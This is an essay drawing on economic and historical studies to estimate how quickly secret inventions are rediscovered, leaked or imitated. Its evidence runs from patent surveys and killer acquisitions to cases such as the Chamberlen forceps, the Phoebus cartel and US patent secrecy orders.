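When someone keeps a capability secret, rivals don't learn that the work is done. Publication stops people who would otherwise have repeated a result, so the published rates of independent discovery should be too low for secrets. Publication also prevents the slowest repeats, so the listed intervals between discoveries are too short for secrets that others eventually match.

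The size of this effect is uncertain, because publication doesn't stop everyone. *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (Kolata, 2006) describes a mathematical result that researchers in different fields had found at least 16 times since the 1950s, each time believing it was new. In a survey of 647 scientists by Aslib, a British association for information specialists, 22 percent said they had come across published information during their current research that they wished they had had at the start, though such information would not always have made the project redundant.

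A change in American patent law provides a more direct test. From 2000, the patent office published most applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues (2020) compared applications from just before and just after the change, and found that earlier publication led to 5 to 15 percent fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. If patents are typical, keeping an invention out of the public record for a few more years increases reinvention only modestly.

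Wars have cut off whole scientific communities for longer. After the First World War broke out, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of the two sides' papers and found that their subjects grew less alike every year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable, one would expect scientists on both sides to keep finding the same things. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. Borjas and Doran (2012) quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on similar problems.

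Secrecy therefore has two opposite effects on rediscovery. It keeps rivals from giving up, but it also deprives them of the published steps that would have led them to the same result. The second effect is probably weak when a single company hides one result in a field where everybody reads the same papers. It is stronger when an entire research program is kept secret. Neither war study establishes how often one side's most important results were also found by the other, since similar titles show only that people worked on similar subjects.

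Critics also object that the lists use a loose definition of "the same discovery." *Progression of the Inevitable* argues that the laser and the transistor were bound to appear at about the time they did, but that their particular designs were not. A stricter definition would remove many pairs from the lists and, in others, date the second invention later, to when it had caught up with the first. This would lower the rate of multiple discovery and lengthen the intervals. The objection is weaker for precisely defined discoveries, such as proteins and theorems. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, collects many cases among theorems, including Cook's theorem in computer science.

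For a withheld capability, though, the loose standard may be the right one. A company with the only working light bulb loses its advantage when a competitor makes a working bulb with a different filament. The strict standard fits better if the holder's version is much cheaper or more reliable than anything a rival can build.

Independence can be just as hard to judge. Merton tells of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who thought of numbering the tables in a textbook by the page they appeared on, and then learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. The handbook was almost certainly on a shelf in Wallis's office, and he thought it possible that he had opened it, though he couldn't remember doing so. Some of the "independent" discoveries on the lists must also have had a forgotten source, so the counts would be too high as a guide to how often people rediscover a secret they couldn't have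 read about.

The lists also overrepresent famous near-ties, because two people who publish in the same month quarrel in public, while a repeat forty years later may pass without comment. Of the 36 multiples on Merton's list from before 1700, 92 percent led to a fight over priority, compared with 33 percent of those from 1900 to 1950. Merton suggests that scientists may have grown used to others making their discoveries first. It is also possible that undisputed repeats from the seventeenth century left little record, so the early part of the list consists mainly of disputed cases.

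This bias makes repeats look both too common and too fast. Simonton replies that the lists probably miss many multiples, especially those with only two discoverers, so the true number could be much higher than the recorded one. That is a fair point about the number of multiples, but the lists may miss even more singletons. The censuses of proteins and patents avoid this problem and give lower rates.

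The table below converts the yearly rates into the chance of a match. It assumes each rate stays constant over time, which is doubtful for any one discovery. The last row uses Clancy's hypothetical rate for an important idea.

| Basis | Chance per year | Match within 5 years | Match within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent rejections (Clancy's upper estimate) | 0.8% | 4% | 15% |
| Scooped scientists, two-year projects | 1–1.5% | 5–7% | 18–26% |
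| Scooped scientists, one-year projects | 2–3% | 10–14% | 33–46% |
| An important idea (hypothetical) | 10% | 41% | 88% |

Most capabilities worth withholding belong near the bottom of the table, because the holder usually isn't the only one who can see their value. For example, government cryptographers kept public-key cryptography secret, but academics found this way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key within a few years of them. Even 10 percent a year could be much too low where several well-funded teams are already competing to reach a known goal. It could be too high for a capability that its holder found by accident, or one that only a handful of people are trying to build. Merton similarly argued that if a funding agency avoids duplication by paying only one team to work on a hard problem, the problem may go unsolved for a long time.

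## Surveys of how fast industrial technology leaks and is imitated

Firms copy one another's products much faster than others reinvent them independently. Clancy's rates of independent discovery were at most a few percent a year, while in one sample of successful patented products, imitators had matched 60 percent within four years of launch. An imitator knows that the product exists, can usually buy one and take it apart, and may be able to hire somebody who worked on it. Economists have asked research managers how soon rivals get this kind of information and how long copying then takes.

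### When rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic figures in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

The second figure varied little between industries. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports that the median answer for new products was six to twelve months in all but one of Mansfield's ten industries.

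The two figures start from different dates. A firm decides to develop a product before it has a working one, and if development takes two years or more, rivals will often hear of the project before it succeeds. They then know only that a competitor thinks the idea is worth the money, but that may be enough for them to start their own work.

*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) reports a 2014 survey that asked firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, similar questions. The average leak took 14.9 months, in the middle of Mansfield's range from three decades earlier, although Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen had expected digital communication to speed up leaks.

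| Time taken | Leak of a research decision (82 firms) | Imitation after market launch (97 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 10% | 11% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 14% |
| 12 to 18 months | 28% | 31% |
| 18 months or more | 30% | 43% |
| Average | 14.9 months | 19.0 months |

These averages leave out every firm that had kept its secret. Of the 423 firms in the main sample, 35 percent reported no leak, and 54 percent reported no imitation in the previous ten years. Including them as cases where the leak or imitation had not yet happened would make the typical times longer, perhaps much longer. The share of products that rivals copied is probably lower than the 46 percent of firms that reported imitation, because many firms sell several products.

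The reported times are rough. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a leak had happened but found it hard to say how long it had taken. Managers also can't report leaks that nobody at their firm noticed, and they may date other leaks to when the firm discovered them.

### From knowing to making

A rival that understands a product still has to develop its own. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarizes his 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, which measured the cost and time of imitating 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long, counting from the start of applied research to the first sale. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the innovating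 firms estimated the figures for those.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40 percent as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from years of making related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and outsiders could not easily get it.

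The 70 percent figure measures how long an imitator works, but the innovator's lead depends just as much on when the imitator starts. Suppose a firm takes five years from first research to launch and decides on full development after one year. If a rival hears of the decision 15 months later, starts at once and takes three and a half years, it reaches the market nine months after the innovator. If the rival instead starts a year after launch, once it understands the finished product, the innovator's lead is four and a half years.

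The firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. If imitators arrived at a constant rate and 60 percent of the innovations were imitated within four years, the hazard would be 0.23 a year and the median lead three years. These figures are for products that had succeeded in the market, which rivals had the most reason to copy.

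Levin and colleagues asked 650 research executives in 130 industries how long a firm would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table shows how many industries had a median answer in each range.

| Innovation | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unpatented product | 85 | 39 | 5 |
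| Typical unpatented process | 74 | 47 | 8 |
| Major unpatented product | 25 | 89 | 15 |
| Major unpatented process | 22 | 84 | 23 |
| Major patented product | 8 | 64 | 57 |
| Major patented process | 4 | 72 | 53 |

By far the most common answer was that duplicating a major unpatented innovation would take one to three years. The executives also thought that, in the median industry, only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and six to ten a typical one. The exclusive period can therefore depend on a small number of rivals, even in a crowded industry.

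How easily rivals can copy a product depends a lot on how hard it is to understand from the outside. Rivals could often work out the composition of an unpatented new drug quickly and cheaply and start making it. Guided missiles and electric welding equipment were very expensive to duplicate, with or without a patent, presumably because they are complex.

The first imitator may also be far ahead of the rest of the industry. Mansfield studied a sample of important new techniques in American coal, steel, railroads and brewing, and found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in an industry to start using one. Many of the slow firms presumably knew about the techniques but saw no reason to hurry, since the firms that expected the highest returns tended to adopt first.

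### Hired engineers and other channels

Levin and colleagues also had the executives rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
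| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Rivals' own research ranked first. A firm that sets out to match a competitor already knows that the technology is possible and often roughly what it does, so this isn't quite independent rediscovery.

Hiring looks like a middling channel overall only because its ratings vary so much between industries. Executives in one group of 43 industries rated it the best way to learn about a new process, at 5.1, while those in another group of 19 industries rated it 2.4. Hiring presumably matters most where the know-how is in people's heads, because an engineer who changes jobs brings knowledge of failed attempts and small adjustments that patents and finished products don't show.

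Some firms use non-compete agreements, which forbid departing employees to work for a rival for a set time. In the 43 industries where hiring rivals' employees worked best for learning about processes, executives rated doing their own research and taking products apart only slightly lower, at 4.6 each. Even a perfectly effective hiring ban would leave rivals those two routes, as well as whatever staff disclose at conferences, so it would probably slow them down less than the score for hiring suggests.

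Temporary staff can also carry information out of a firm. Consultants learn about projects early and have other clients. In the Flemish survey, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that each additional outside consultant working on a firm's research was associated with a 2.4 percentage point higher chance of a leak. Firms with many consultants may differ in other ways, but the result held after the researchers controlled for firm size, industry and research spending.

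It can be hard to tell afterwards which channel a rival used. The law firm Finnegan notes that companies accused of stealing trade secrets often claim independent discovery, even when a competitor's former employee had exposed them to its confidential information. They then have to show that this information did not contaminate their own development work. Executives answering a survey don't have to provide such evidence, so the ratings may well give too much credit to the firms' own research and too little to the people they hired.

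Keeping more secrets may also encourage rivals to try harder to uncover them. In 2026, Purdue University described a study which found that firms relying more heavily on trade secrecy faced more intense reverse engineering, in which competitors take products apart to learn from them. The proposed explanation is that rivals turn to the product when they can't learn from patents or publications. Another possible explanation is that firms with unusually good technology both hide more and attract more attention.

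### A century of shrinking leads

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (2001), Agarwal and Gort measured the time from each of 46 major product innovations' commercial introduction until competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

Secrecy can explain only part of this fall. In 1900, competitors might have stayed out of a market because it was too small, or because few of them had the money and staff to enter. Agarwal and Gort attributed the fall mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, but also to bigger markets and more potential entrants.

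Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, object that 46 products is a small sample for a hundred years, and that choosing products known to have been important could bias the result. The dates were also accurate only to the nearest year. Their own study went through every new product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004, kept the 630 products that three researchers agreed were new to the world, and searched for the first competitor to announce something similar. Among products for which they found a competitor, the average lead fell from 377 days for those announced in 1985 to 171 days for those announced in 2004.

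The two declines are proportionally similar, at about 3 percent a year in the older data and 4 percent in the newer. The lengths are much harder to compare because the newer sample is full of foods, drinks, soaps and cosmetics, and leaves out drugs and cars, whose start dates were obscured by publicity before launch. A new soft drink takes less work to copy than most things a company or government would want to withhold, so the older data's 3.4 years is probably the better guide.

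A third of the 630 products never had a recorded competitor, and the averages exclude them. The longest lead among the rest was 625 days. It would be strange if no competitor had taken longer than that to arrive over twenty years, so the search probably missed some late arrivals, which would make the average lead too short.

Researchers also use citations to time the spread of knowledge. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, studied scientific papers written between 1981 and 1999 at 200 leading American research firms and 110 universities. They modeled the chance that a later paper cites an earlier one after *L* years as proportional to e^(−β₁*L*) × (1 − e^(−β₂*L*)). The first factor falls as the earlier work goes out of date, and the second rises as more people hear of it. With their estimates, citations peak after about 1/β₁ years, and the average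 lag is about twice that.

Citations by one firm's scientists to another firm's papers peaked after 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for the same firms' patents. Science from the same field took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest. Drugs and communications were among the fast industries, and metals and machinery were among the slow ones.

These lags are much longer than Mansfield's one year because they include the time people need to do new work and publish it. Scientists' citations to their own firm's papers peaked at 1.8 years, even though the scientists could have read those papers before publication. Getting the knowledge from another firm therefore seems to add only about a year and a half. Patent citations are a weaker guide to what inventors knew, since examiners and attorneys often choose them.

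None of this work was secret, so the lags show how slowly firms build on what they are free to read.

### Products on sale and processes kept in-house

Nearly all of these figures come from firms that were selling something. A firm that sells a product has to tell customers what the product does, and competitors can buy it too. But a firm can keep a new way of making steel or refining oil inside its plant, because it sells only the steel or the oil.

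Levin and colleagues asked executives to rate ways of protecting an innovation on a seven-point scale. Secrecy scored 4.31 for processes and 3.57 for products, while patents against copying scored 3.52 for processes and 4.33 for products. Lead time, the advantage of being first, scored higher than both, at 5.11 for processes and 5.41 for products.

In the table of duplication times, processes took only slightly longer to copy than products, a smaller gap than one might expect. This is probably because the executives were estimating how long it would take to duplicate an innovation they knew a competitor had. Their estimates therefore exclude the time before outsiders learn that a process exists, when secrecy should help most. Davison found that other patents cite product patents sooner than process patents, which fits the idea that knowledge of products spreads faster. But this evidence covers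 only processes that their owners chose to disclose.

If a firm uses a capability only in-house and never sells the results, the capability is even better protected, because rivals have nothing to take apart. They can still hire the people who built it or do the research themselves. It seems reasonable to expect such a capability to stay exclusive for longer than the one to three years typical of major unpatented innovations, at least when rivals don't know about it.

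The surveys can't show how much longer it would last, because the executives could describe only the processes they had heard of.

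## Inventions that firms shelved or left unused

A firm can also keep an invention from the public by not using it. In three large surveys, economists asked inventors what became of their patented inventions. Owners had left between 36 and 45 percent of the patents unused several years after applying for them, and had seldom done so only to stop a rival.

### How many patents go unused

*Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of the inventors of 9,017 European patents from the mid-1990s. The owners neither used nor licensed about 36 percent of the patents. Roughly half of these were meant to block competitors, and the rest were simply left "sleeping". Large firms left 40 percent of their patents unused, compared with 18 percent for firms with fewer than 100 employees. A likely reason is that a large firm with its own patent department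 can afford to patent minor inventions too.

*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) collected answers on 22,567 patent applications from 2003 to 2005 in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States. Of the companies' patents with usable answers, 26 percent were unused blocking patents and 13 percent were sleeping patents.

Both surveys inferred the purpose of an unused patent from the reasons for applying. But in Torrisi and colleagues' data, 67 percent of patents met the test for blocking others as one motive, and firms used these about as often as the rest. A blocking motive is therefore weak evidence of why a firm later left a patent unused.

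*Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) surveyed American inventors whose companies had sought patents in Europe and Japan as well as at home, which companies seldom do for trivial inventions. Four to seven years after the application, 721 of 1,618 patents were not in commercial use. Inventors could give more than one reason for this, and most did. In 48 percent of the unused cases the firm was still exploring the possibilities, and in 30 percent a change in technology or the market had made the invention less valuable. About a third of the unused patents served to block other firms, and about a quarter kept rivals from inventing around another patent.

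| Survey | Unused patents | Unused and meant to block rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Giuri and colleagues | 36% | 19% |
| Torrisi and colleagues | 39% | 26% |
| Walsh and colleagues | 45% | 17% at least partly, 3% only for that reason |

Firms may thus deliberately suppress anywhere from 3 to 26 percent of inventions, depending on the question asked. For inventions that would otherwise have reached customers, the share is probably closer to 3 percent, because a patent that blocks rivals may cover a second-best version of something already on sale. In the 1940s, for example, du Pont patented over 200 substitutes for nylon to protect nylon.

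Most unused inventions are not worth using. Giuri and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which the owner would have sold each patent on the day it was granted. For about 68 percent of all patents, used or not, that price was under a million euros. Walsh and colleagues found that, excluding patents firms were still considering, 82 percent of unused patents had failed at least in part for technical or market reasons.

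Many owners eventually stop paying the fees that keep a patent in force, and anyone may then use the invention. The legal scholar Gruner reports that owners abandon most US patents, and that later patents cite the abandoned ones less than half as often as those kept in force. If nobody makes an invention even after its patent has lapsed, suppression is a poor explanation.

These surveys recorded whether patents were in use at a single point in time, so they cannot measure how long an invention stays unused. Some of the patents that firms were "still exploring" must have reached the market later, so the censoring problem applies here too. The surveys also exclude inventions that firms never patented.

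### Buying a competitor's project to end it

Takeovers provide stronger evidence of deliberate shelving because researchers can compare similar projects under different owners. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years. They counted a takeover as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or drug project that treated the same kind of illness by the same mechanism. Projects bought in overlapping takeovers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development than projects bought in other takeovers. Before the takeovers, development had proceeded similarly in both groups.

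The drop was concentrated where the buyer faced few competing drugs and where its own patent still had long to run, so that it had the most to lose. Cunningham and colleagues also tested other explanations. The result held for targets that had just one drug, which suggests that buyers were not simply keeping the best of several projects. Only 22 percent of the inventors went to work for the buyer, which suggests that hiring them was not the main aim. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the takeovers in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were "killer acquisitions", made to end the target's project.

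The drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats a rare form of infant seizures. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it.

Most of these projects were unfinished, and many would have failed anyway, so few of them count as working capabilities that someone withheld. They do show that a company gains little by shelving a competing drug if two other companies are about to launch similar ones.

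### Why a patent hides so little

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and the application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. The owner can still keep the invention off the market, but only in countries where they hold a patent, and only until the patent expires about 20 years after filing. Meanwhile, rivals can read the application, improve on the invention and prepare for the patent to expire.

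An American applicant who does not file abroad can ask the patent office not to publish the application until it grants the patent, and a secrecy order stops publication altogether. An inventor who wants to keep an invention secret permanently would do better not to apply for a patent.

In *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, Saunders and Levine (2004) recount that researchers at the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers came to believe in the 1960s that they could remove the cancer-causing substances from cigarette smoke. Company lawyers attended the project's meetings, collected everyone's notes and forbade the assistant research director to publish. Liggett never sold the safer cigarette, partly because doing so would imply that its other cigarettes were unsafe. But it patented the process, and the application described a reduction in cancer in mice. The press reported that a cigarette company had admitted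 that smoking causes cancer, and Liggett had to issue a denial.

The same rules can be used to test legends about suppressed patents. In a famous American one, the oil or car industry bought up a carburetor that would let a car travel 200 miles on a gallon of gasoline. The inventor Charles Pogue did patent several carburetors in the 1930s. US patents then lasted 17 years from the grant, so the last of these expired in the early 1950s. Anyone has since been free to build the device from Pogue's drawings, and the oil shortages of the 1970s gave every carmaker a reason to try, but none has sold one. It is much more likely that the carburetor did not perform as Pogue claimed than that every manufacturer joined a plot to suppress it.

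This test works only on stories about inventions whose patents have expired. It cannot rule out a delay of ten or fifteen years, which a patent owner can legally impose.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

The longest well-known case of private withholding is that of obstetric forceps, an unpatented tool with two curved blades that grip a baby's head during a difficult birth. According to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*, Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631, probably invented them. His family kept them secret for over a hundred years.

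The design was so simple that a single look would have revealed how it worked. But the Chamberlens charged for deliveries and did not sell the forceps, so no competitor could buy a pair and examine it. In popular accounts, they also brought the instrument in a huge gilded box, blindfolded the mother and rang bells to cover the clink of metal. Beach Combing (2017), in *The Male Midwives Called Peter and the Empty Box Trick*, could not trace that story to any source before 1950, and a thorough history of the family from 1882 does not mention it.

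Very few people knew the secret at any one time. At the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, a group of five would have about a 12 percent chance of leaking a secret in a century. The family's wish to sell was a greater threat. Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to find a buyer. According to Phillips in *Men-Midwives of the past*, he tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day. The attempt failed and killed the woman. The family sought a patent in the 1680s but did not get one, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*. *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition, found in the family's old house, with a hint that the House of Commons could buy the secret.

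Hugh Chamberlen is thought to have sold the secret of the obstetric forceps to a Dutch obstetrician, Hendrik van Roonhuysen, in 1692. According to Hektoen International, a medical history journal, he handed over only one of the two blades, so the sale may not have revealed the whole instrument.

Other practitioners had forceps some time before the 1730s. A medical journal's review of *The Principles and Practice of Obstetric Medicine* argues that a man named Drinkwater owned a pair well before 1725, and that another named Dusée had used and improved his own pair before a description appeared in 1733. That year Edmund Chapman's *An essay on the improvement of midwifery* gave the first published account of the instrument.

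It is unclear whether these men reinvented forceps or heard about them. Mental Floss suggests the secret slipped out and that others also seem to have had the idea independently. Hektoen International says Hugh's son, who had no male heir, let the secret leak. The case therefore cannot be used as evidence for or against independent rediscovery.

Hugh had also announced in 1672 that his family had a secret method, in the foreword to his English translation of Mauriceau's textbook, but he did not say what it was. Wiener's argument about the atomic bomb would suggest that knowing a method existed put competitors halfway to finding it, yet they took decades more. Perhaps they did not believe him. The death in Paris can't have helped his credibility, and secret remedies were so common that a doctor's boast about one was weak evidence that it worked.

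### An answering machine and a camera

In 1900 the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen showed a machine in Paris that recorded telephone messages on a magnetized wire. AT&T, which held the American telephone monopoly, began researching magnetic recording at Bell Laboratories in 1930. By 1934 the engineer Clarence Hickman had built an answering machine there, and for six months it took messages from people who called the laboratory. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* says AT&T's customers had to wait another 17 years for one.

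AT&T shelved a telephone recording machine that worked. Saunders and Levine, drawing on research by the historian Mark Clark, cite company memoranda in which managers worried that people would avoid the telephone if their calls might be recorded. The managers feared that businesses might stop negotiating by telephone and that callers might stop discussing illegal or immoral matters. AT&T also wanted to keep outside equipment off its lines.

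Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* gives a much longer period because it counts roughly how long Hickman's work stayed unknown, until Clark came across the laboratory notebook in the company archives. Buyers could get magnetic recorders long before then. The German company AEG exhibited a tape recorder in 1935. During the Second World War, the US government paid the Armour Research Foundation and Brush Development to develop recorders for the military, and a consumer market followed.

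Bell had almost no period of exclusive access to magnetic recording. AT&T could keep answering machines from its customers for 17 years only because it controlled what they could attach to a telephone line.

The case is also a reason to be careful with what owners report about their unused patents. AT&T audited over 9,000 of its own patents in the 1930s, the same decade it shelved Hickman's machine. According to Walsh and colleagues, it attributed about 70 percent of the unused ones to failure and the other 30 percent to uses still to come. By its own account, then, the company was deliberately holding back practically none.

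Kodak's 1975 digital camera was far from being a product. Kodak barred its inventor, Steve Sasson, from talking about it in public or showing it to outsiders, according to NextShark's *Why the Man Who Invented the Digital Camera in 1975 Was Forced*. That secrecy mattered less after the patent came out in 1978. Snopes adds that Kodak kept developing digital cameras and later earned substantial sums from the patent, which suggests the company was not trying to suppress the invention.

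Fuji announced a portable digital camera in 1988, thirteen years after Sasson's prototype. By then image sensors and memory chips had improved enormously across the industry. Sasson's estimate that digital pictures would need 15 to 20 years to match film was fairly accurate. According to Smarthistory's *Digital Photography (12 of 12)* (2017), a chapter from the George Eastman Museum, digital overtook film within 25 years of the prototype. An earlier launch by Kodak might have sped up some of this progress, but for most of the thirteen years nobody could have sold a good digital camera at a price ordinary people would pay.

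### When competitors agree to wait

If several firms can supply something, any one of them can bring it to market, so they can withhold it only if they all agree and keep out anyone who hasn't agreed.

The world's main light bulb makers held back longer-lasting bulbs for about fifteen years. In 1924 they formed the Phoebus cartel, which set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs, well below what some members had been selling. According to Saunders and Levine, the cartel ran a testing laboratory in Switzerland, officially to standardize quality but really to limit how long bulbs lasted, so that people would buy more of them. Some limit also made engineering sense, since a filament that runs hotter gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. Any competent lamp maker knew how to make longer-lasting bulbs. The restriction broke down during the Depression and the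 Second World War, as patents expired and new competitors began selling them.

The basic technology of the fluorescent lamp was widely known in the 1920s, but General Electric and Westinghouse wanted to saturate the market for ordinary bulbs first, and the electric utilities feared that efficient lamps would cut demand for power. The two companies brought out fluorescent lamps in 1938, when a smaller company, Sylvania, introduced its own.

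American carmakers' smog controls are the best-known postwar case. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install them only on dates they all accepted. The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything.

The alleged agreement lasted about sixteen years, but the specific delays in the complaint were much shorter. For example, according to the complaint, the companies could have fitted crankcase fume controls to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year but waited until 1963. They also told California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, which made such controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then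 found that they could meet the earlier date with their own designs.

| Case | Start | First match | What ended the withholding | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric forceps | By 1631 | Perhaps 1692, by sale; certainly before 1733 | Sale, leaks, possibly reinvention, then publication | At least 61 years to the reported sale, and 102 to publication |
| Bell's answering machine | 1934 | Others already had magnetic recording | Wartime funding of other makers and the demand that followed | 17 years to AT&T's own release |
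| Kodak's digital camera | 1975 | 1988 (Fuji) | Better chips and competing cameras | 13 years to the match, 16 to Kodak's own release |
| Longer-lasting light bulbs | 1924 | Other makers already could | Expired patents, new competitors and war | About 15 years |
| Smog controls | 1953 (alleged) | 1964 (independent makers) | California's approval of outsiders' devices, then a lawsuit | 11 years to the match, 16 to the settlement |

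### Why some of these lasted so long

Only the forceps stayed both secret and useful for generations. This was possible because only a few relatives knew how they worked, the family could use them on paying customers without letting anyone inspect them, and for much of the time few people seem to have been looking for such a tool. The midwives who attended most births had no reason to think one existed.

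Kodak and Bell met some of these conditions. Hardly anyone outside Kodak was trying to build a digital camera in 1975, because there was no market for one, and Bell tested Hickman's machine on its own premises. But in both cases other people already knew the principle or could soon read about it. The light bulb and smog cases met none of the conditions. The withholding lasted because the firms that could have supplied the product had agreed not to, and the agreements weakened once outsiders entered the market.

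A withheld capability that several rivals are seeking is more like the fluorescent lamp than the forceps. Its owner can delay it only while every capable competitor also holds back, which usually lasts until a smaller one sees a chance to gain. These firms all held back to protect their income, and they released their inventions when they began to lose sales by waiting. A company that fears misuse, as some technology companies did with face recognition, might accept lost sales for longer, but it has no more control over its rivals.

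None of these durations is typical, because the cases are famous for being striking. Saunders and Levine collected about forty reports of suppression, studied twenty closely and say that the ones they present are selective. They did not check whether anyone had sold the same technologies elsewhere. They also tried to build a model to predict when firms suppress inventions, but gave up because the circumstances varied too much.

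The forceps may have been one of many secrets kept by obstetric practitioners. The 1882 history that Beach Combing consulted quotes the eighteenth-century obstetrician William Smellie, who had heard an eminent colleague say that every practitioner he knew claimed to have some secret. Nearly all of those secrets are forgotten. Many were presumably worthless, and others may have leaked to a colleague within a few years without anyone recording the date.

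## Inventions and discoveries that governments kept secret

A government can usually keep an invention secret much longer than a firm can, because it loses no sales by waiting and can imprison people who reveal the secret. Thousands of American patent applications have been under secrecy orders for more than twenty years. But a government can't stop outsiders from making the same discovery. In the best-documented cases, they did so within about three to sixteen years, and the government admitted its own earlier discovery only afterward.

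### Patent applications under secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 permanently authorized the United States government to impose secrecy orders on patent applications. Agencies can renew these orders every year. Under the U.S. Code, an order in effect during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An owner who discloses the invention in violation of the order can lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison.

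The US Patent and Trademark Office expects only about five petitions a year from owners asking it to end a secrecy order, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The notice describes three types of order. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports, and it lets the owner use the invention widely and apply for patents in certain foreign countries. Another covers classified information, and a general order covers everything else.

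Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, has published the Patent Office's counts for many years. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024, which end on September 30. An anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since, gives figures for 2025 that fit the earlier totals exactly. The older rows come from FAS for 2006 and 2018, and from Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008* (2008).

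| Fiscal year | New orders | Rescinded | In force at year's end | Rescinded, as a share of those in force at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 108 | 81 | 4,942 | 1.6% |
| 2008 | 68 | 47 | 5,023 | 0.9% |
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.6% |
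| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 0.5% |

From 2020 to 2025, agencies ended about 0.3 percent of the orders each year. If that rate stayed constant, half of the orders would still be in force after 230 years. This is not a forecast, because the rate was several times higher in 2006 and 2018, and a change of policy could raise it again.

More than 4,000 of the 6,543 orders in force at the end of the 2025 fiscal year must have begun before 2005, even if every later order is still in force. The office issued 1,171 orders between 2005 and 2015 and 1,114 from 2016 to 2025, excluding 2019. Allowing about a hundred for 2019, the total since 2005 is about 2,400.

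Orders that have ended give a different impression of how long secrecy lasts. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identifies 2,121 American-owned patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under a secrecy order. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, most commonly one year, and at most 23 years. The sample excludes the thousands of orders still in force.

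Much of the difference is probably because agencies soon lose interest in some inventions and renew the secrecy orders on others more or less automatically. Many of the short orders had no practical effect, because a typical application in those years took about 23 months to become a patent anyway, and the patent office did not publish applications before then.

The length of a secrecy order is also a poor measure of how long an invention stays exclusive. The order binds the applicant, but a rival who has the same idea and never applies for an American patent can use it freely. A foreign government may have matched the invention decades ago without anyone at the Patent Office knowing.

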